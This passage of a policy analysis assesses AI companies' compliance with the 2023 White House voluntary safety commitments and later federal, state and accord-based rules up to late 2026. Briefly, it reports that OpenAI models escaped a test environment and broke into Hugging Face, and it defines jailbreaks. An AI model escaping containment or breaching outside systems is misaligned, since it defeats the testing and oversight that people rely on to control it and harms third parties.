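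Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral, which Senator Warner had urged to sign, would have made a useful comparison. If they had scored as well as similar signatories, the case for the commitments would have looked weak. The researchers recommended that companies in any future agreement report after six months on what they had done for each commitment, partly to show whether signing had changed anything. Morar and Trivedi had proposed something similar in 2023.

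### The criteria the researchers had to write

The study is also relevant to the 2023 complaint that the commitments were vague. Wang and colleagues could not score the companies from the text of the commitments alone, because it does not specify what would count as keeping a promise. They had to write a criterion for each of the 30 indicators, and they refined the criteria as they worked.

Some of the criteria could easily have been different. To earn the point for protecting children, a company had to work with organisations that fight child sexual abuse material, or design its services to reduce the risk of such material. OpenAI earned the point, but a researcher who took "protecting children" to mean protecting young users, the concern behind the 2026 state lawsuits, might have given it a zero.

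Companies earned the point for "empowering trust and safety teams" only if they named such a team and showed that it had enough resources or authority. Cohere had a Responsibility Council, and OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but neither body counted. A looser criterion would have raised several companies' scores.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The researchers considered this substantial, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and uneven detail in the companies' documents. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little, though the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too wide to result from the choice of criteria.

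The critics were right that outsiders could not judge compliance from the text. But the researchers took all 30 indicators from the commitments' own words, and most were questions a company could answer with a short public statement.

### The first anniversary

In July 2024, a year after the first announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done on each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence on information sharing, outside reports of flaws and public reporting. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, a summary of her article, described the progress as welcome but the effect of the commitments as unclear.

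Unlike the later study, Heikkilä relied mainly on what companies told her, so they could mention unpublished work but could also leave things out. Both reviews found that companies did better on technical fixes than on giving outsiders access, which makes that conclusion more credible than either review would alone.

Merve Hickok, who had complained in 2023 about the companies' influence on policymakers, told Heikkilä that she saw some good practices. But she thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI, according to Hindi's *Hickok* (2024). Nonnecke also commented for the article. *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation*, from her institute, CITRIS, mentions both positive progress and areas for improvement. This is much less enthusiastic than "game changer", the phrase she had used a year earlier.

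Transformer's anniversary review was more critical and called compliance "patchy". Zach Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. His main example was the fourth commitment. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, or ways of getting a model to help with misuse. The commitment gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of what bounties should uncover, so these programmes missed much of its purpose. They arguably still complied, since a company could simply add AI systems to an existing programme.

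Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, but the 2025 study gave OpenAI full marks for bounties, partly because the company had expanded its programme to include model issues. Either OpenAI changed the programme in the five months between the two assessments or one of them is wrong. The researchers relied on OpenAI's own description, and people who report flaws may find the programme narrower than the announcement suggested.

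Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer that companies had put together "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. Even when a company claimed to have red-teamed its models thoroughly, he said, outsiders did not know the results or exactly what it had tested for. His complaint concerns both the first commitment, on red-teaming, and the sixth, on public reports, which were supposed to supply that information.

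In December 2024, seventeen months after the first companies signed, outsiders still had to ask companies about their progress on the commitments. That month the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office to request a statement for a planned report on all the signatories. The email also asked about a separate accord on AI in elections.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

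The clearest dispute over a single promise began when Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free without publishing anything about its safety tests. This happened on 25 March 2025, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of powerful AI. In the sixth commitment, Google had promised to publish reports for all significant new public releases within scope. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta published a safety document with new models.

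On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental". Google had still not published a report a week after its first statement, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises to the US government. According to Fortune, Google later called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

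Whether Google broke the promise depends on three phrases in the commitment:

- **"Public releases."** The word "experimental" does not help Google much. Anyone could use the model, and the commitment has no exception for early versions.
- **"Significant" and "within scope."** Google had said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly claim that the model was minor or behind the frontier. Nolan and Kahn thought the model was almost certainly in scope.
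- **"Publish reports."** This is Google's best defence, because the commitment sets no date. A company that publishes three weeks late has still published.

On 16 April Google released its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which called the model the company's most advanced for complex tasks. Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series was generally available. That report appeared in late June, about three months after the public began using the model.

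On a literal reading, Google was late but did not break the promise. This defence works only because the commitments set no dates for the reports, an omission to which Morar and Trivedi had objected in 2023. But the reports were supposed to include the results of tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", which are most useful to outsiders when deployment begins. A company with no deadline can withhold its report until most people have moved on to the next model.

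Critics also faulted the April document's content. Kevin Bankston, who advised the Center for Democracy & Technology on AI governance, called its information on safety evaluations "meager". In Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that so little information, released so late, made it impossible to verify Google's public commitments. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project noted that Google had last published results of dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Their concern goes beyond the sixth commitment, because without a proper report outsiders could not tell whether Google had used independent experts, as it had promised in the first.

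### Other late or thin reports

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a system that carries out long research tasks online, weeks before publishing its safety document. Critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that these failures were "particularly disappointing" because the same companies had volunteered to produce such reports, first for the Biden administration and then under a G7 code of conduct.

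The three cases conflict with the sixth commitment to different degrees. Llama 4 came with a report, so the complaint was about the report's quality, which the commitment barely addresses. OpenAI did publish a report, and it could also have argued that Deep Research was a new product, not a new model. Google's gap was the hardest to excuse because it concerned a new flagship model. Google had also not published a report on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, when Dataconomy wrote in April. But if Flash was weaker than Pro, the commitment's scope clause probably excluded it.

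Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. David Evan Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, had described the same pressure to a Senate subcommittee the previous September. He recalled that Facebook had cut back on viral videos in 2018 and that TikTok then took the audience. He called the White House commitments "positive steps. But not enough."

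These disputes partly weaken the case of the 2023 critics who saw no value in promising to continue existing practice. Publishing a safety report with a major model had become normal among the leading companies, but some of them then became less consistent about it. Because the promise was in writing, journalists could quote it against Google within days. Google published its document a week after Nolan and Kahn's article, but it had already said one was coming, so the article may have made little difference. The publicity did not lead Google to publish the longer report any earlier than planned.

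British politicians took up the case that summer in a letter, which Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported in late August, two months after the longer report had appeared. The lawmakers relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain had helped to negotiate and which Google and other companies had accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies also promise in those commitments to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models' risks. The White House text has no equivalent, so the British complaint about government testing would have had little basis there. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

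## Whether the commitments delayed binding rules or led to them

Journalists and lawmakers could only embarrass Google over its late safety report, because no American law in early 2025 required the company to publish one. In July 2023, Axios had described voluntary promises as a tactic technology companies had used to head off legislation, as with social media, and sceptics expected the AI promises to relieve the pressure on Congress in the same way. The administration instead predicted that the promises would lead to binding rules. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told Axios that legislation would be needed to "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring".

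The two predictions are partly compatible. Axios also thought most AI companies had accepted that some regulation was inevitable and were acting early to make sure lawmakers heard their ideas. Such a company might welcome a law modelled on its own promises but resist a stricter one.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023, a little over three months after the first seven companies made their commitments. The first principle it lists is safety, which it ties to "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The commitments had included testing but no requirement to standardise it.

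The order also made some reporting compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, and so had the statutory basis that an executive order needs to bind private companies. It told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on three subjects:

- their plans for training such models, and how they protected the training from intruders;
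- who held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The last two subjects match the third and first commitments. Companies that had publicly promised to protect their model weights now had to tell the government how they did so.

The order also replaced the vaguest phrase in the July text, which covered models "overall more powerful" than the frontier, with a threshold that companies could measure and officials could check. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That was probably more than any model on the market had used, so the order, like the July text, mostly concerned the next generation.

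The order required companies to report the results of red-team tests but did not require them to run any, so a company that tested little would have had little to report. The results went to officials, whereas companies had promised in the sixth commitment to report publicly.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The compulsory scheme had lasted less than fifteen months, and the promises it was meant to strengthen remained in place. Zients had been right that only legislation would make the administration's work last.

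Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the administration followed up with the executive order because it recognised that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough". This is the best direct testimony for the prediction that the commitments would lead to binding rules, although Buchanan was defending his own work. The White House was already drafting the order when the companies signed, so it was not a response to how well they had kept their promises. The talks may still have helped by showing officials which practices the companies would accept.

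### Congress from the forums to the 2026 bills

The Senate held nine private forums on AI, starting the day after the second group of companies signed, and Chuck Schumer's working group followed them with a roadmap in May 2024. AI Now's co-executive directors, Kak and Myers West, said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". They argued that Congress already had plenty of evidence and proposals, and that the forums had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process that industry dominated. They called the roadmap's long list of proposals "no substitute for enforceable law", and worried that its plan to spend $32 billion on AI research would strengthen the companies that already owned the infrastructure.

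Kak and Myers West's charge is about Schumer's forums, not the White House commitments, and concerns the forums' effect more than anyone's motive. Schumer was already planning the forums when the companies signed the commitments in July, so the commitments did not produce them. If Kak and Myers West were right, Congress delayed its own action independently of the White House.

Congress has since passed no law requiring AI developers to test their models, protect the weights or publish safety reports. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 comes closest to addressing one of the abuses in Senator Warner's letters. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them. The act applies to people who post the images and sites that host them, not to the companies whose models produce them.

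A much broader proposal that year, which Republicans put into a budget bill, would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Senators who agreed on almost nothing else about AI voted to let states keep acting, but they did not then pass a federal rule.

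Pressure for binding rules rose sharply in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lawmakers introduced several bills that month. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make developers of the largest models disclose details of how those models work, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents to the government and accept outside reviews (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

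A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach, which inspired the bill, began inside a test, so the bill as drafted might not have covered it.

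None of these bills became law that autumn. Saxena counted eleven AI bills that had cleared the House Science Committee in July, none of which had reached the floor by mid-September. "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet," said Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), three years after they had proposed licences and an oversight body. By 29 September the wider talks between the parties had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

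The objections lawmakers gave in public had little to do with voluntary promises. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). He offered a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as further delay. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

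Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). Around the end of September, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill of his, and he vowed to keep pushing it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

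In November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, to expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in force. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. But a bill would still have to get past a filibuster and a possible veto, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that many proposals will fail before the 2028 elections. Meanwhile, House Democratic committee leaders had asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but compliance was voluntary, as it was with the 2023 commitments.

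### The state laws

California's SB 53 of 2025, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 require frontier developers to publish their safety practices or submit them to audit. Congress had not passed such a law.

California adopted binding rules on its second attempt. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut them down. He objected partly because smaller models might prove just as dangerous, which was close to Warner's complaint about the commitments. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires less of companies and still covers only the largest models. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both took their threshold, 10^26 operations, from Biden's order rather than from the commitments' scope clause.

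SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The table compares the eight commitments with the closest duties in SB 53 and in SB 942, California's law on watermarking.

| Commitment of 2023 | Closest duty in the two California laws | Maximum civil penalty |
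|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Publish the results of catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement (SB 53) | $1 million per violation |
| Information sharing | Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days (SB 53) | $1 million per violation |
| Weight security | Publish and follow practices for securing unreleased weights (SB 53) | $1 million per violation |
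| Bug bounties | None | None |
| Watermarking | Mark AI-made images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool (SB 942) | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| Public reports | Publish a report no later than a new model's release (SB 53) | $1 million per violation |
| Research on societal risks | None | None |
| Society's greatest challenges | None | None |

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a model, whereas the sixth commitment set no deadline. A delay like Google's in 2025 would now expose a large developer to a penalty.

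SB 942, the watermarking statute, is the closest match in detail. Like the fifth commitment, it excludes text, calls for a tool that recognises a company's own output, and does not require the mark to identify the user. It differs in covering any provider with more than a million monthly users, whether or not its model is at the frontier.

Lawyers who wanted the Federal Trade Commission to act on the 2023 commitments had to argue that a promise made at the White House was a claim to consumers. California's SB 53 solves that problem by requiring a company to write down its own safety practices and penalising it for failing to follow them. The company still chooses much of the content, so a cautious one could promise little, as it could have in 2023.

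Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, omits the bias testing and privacy research that the companies had promised in the commitments. It focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Emily Bender, who thought the drafters of the commitments had worried too much about speculative dangers, would probably find SB 53 worse in that respect.

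The Trump administration opposed many such laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that a December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and ordered cuts to some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have replaced all three states' frontier AI laws with a federal version, but Trahan later proposed keeping any that were more protective.

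### Executive Order 14409 and the August letter

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which returned to a voluntary approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before they release it to other trusted partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, partly because he thought its review period was too long.

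Under President Trump's executive order on government review of AI models, agencies must first build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which scores make a model a "covered frontier model" (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. It goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect, since it gives officials a part in testing and the commitments did not. But the review covers only hacking, and a company can decline it.

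The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration took a much blunter approach. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from two models called Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the restriction after eighteen days of private negotiations with the company.

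In a letter that his office released on 4 August, Warner and four other Democratic senators called the administration's approach ad hoc and opaque, though they accepted that it may have had real security concerns (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They warned that customers who could not rely on American models might turn to Chinese ones, and asked nine questions about the standards, the legal powers and a company's right of appeal. They wrote that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

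Warner's complaint had changed since 2023, when he worried that the promises covered too few models and thought Congress was responsible for passing a law. In 2026 the government had a voluntary review and an emergency power that could take a model offline overnight, and had published no rules on when officials would use either. The letter makes a good case for a statute, but it does not show that the 2023 commitments caused the lack of one.

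### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had never signed the 2023 commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Inflection did not sign either, so the accord lacked three of the seven companies that first made the 2023 commitments.

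The accord has four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses it. A committee of the company's board receives the findings and sees that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

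The most valuable proposal Morar and Trivedi made in July 2023 was for outside audits, which the companies rejected or never considered at the time. The accord is clearly stronger than the commitments on audits. It is weaker on disclosure, because companies do not have to publish the audit results, and it carries no penalties (PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*). The 2023 companies had promised public reports. None of the four layers covers watermarking, bias or privacy.

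The accord also makes a weaker promise about legislation than the July 2023 preamble, which called the commitments a first step towards "binding obligations". The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and called the document "morally binding".

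Some of the reactions resembled those of July 2023. NEPM noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research institute on technology and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm to Americans. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought the accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement, much as defenders of the 2023 commitments had preferred quick promises to waiting for legislation.

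Sanger, a New York Times reporter, thought the accord closely echoed Biden's 2023 commitments, and asked whether a framework that seemed plausible in 2023 was enough after AI agents had escaped their test environments. He said the accord went further in one respect, a commitment to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. That seems too generous, because the terms that other outlets report provide for an outside auditor or evaluator, who need not work inside the company. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators in an essay earlier that month.

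In December, after officials met the six companies, the White House also announced target dates, which the Biden administration had not done. The targets are an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards and a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting on time, but the dates let anyone tell whether a company is late.

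Compulsory rules were still under consideration. The reported charter of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials with 120 days to report, proposed examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) also noted that the group would consider how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. Trahan objected that the initiative had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

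### Would Congress have acted without the promises?

There is decent evidence that the commitments influenced later rules. Executive Order 14110 made companies report on two of the same subjects, and the watermarking statute shares several specific features with the fifth commitment. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the phrase "unreleased model weights", which is also in the heading of the third commitment. Some of this resemblance may instead come from industry practice. Leading companies were already red-teaming models and writing safety reports before July 2023, so a lawmaker who copied those practices would have produced a similar text without any White House agreement. SB 53's main duty, to publish a safety framework and follow it, is closer to the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 than to anything in the 2023 text.

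The states are also the best evidence against the claim that voluntary promises stop legislation. The companies had made their promises to the whole country, and three states, including California and New York, passed laws anyway. The comparison is imperfect because Democrats controlled all three state governments, and because the states may have acted precisely because Congress had not. Still, it suggests that federal legislation stalled mostly for reasons specific to Washington.

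A Republican objection blocked Warner's bill after Trump and the companies signed the accord on 29 September, but the accord cannot have caused the stalemate. Everett and Gold had reported that the Senate talks were already stalling that morning, hours before the signing. The accord may have made it easier for opponents to keep refusing.

The absence of a federal AI law is also weak evidence that the commitments delayed one, because Congress rarely passes laws of this kind. It still has not passed the general privacy law that the Federal Trade Commission requested in 2000. Suppose, with invented figures, that Congress had a 10% chance of passing a comparable AI law by the end of 2026 if the companies had promised nothing, and that their promises cut the chance to 5%. The sceptics would be right that the promises did damage, but Congress would have failed to act 95% of the time with the promises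 and 90% of the time without them. A reader who began undecided between the two views, and then learned that there was no law, should be only about 51% confident that the promises had hurt.

A record of someone citing the commitments to argue against a bill would be much better evidence that they delayed binding rules. A congressional aide described Facebook's lobbyists using promises this way against the Honest Ads Act. Lawmakers who publicly objected to the AI bills of 2026 said the bills were too broad, rushed and a burden on innovation. They did not cite the 2023 commitments, though lobbyists may have done so in private.
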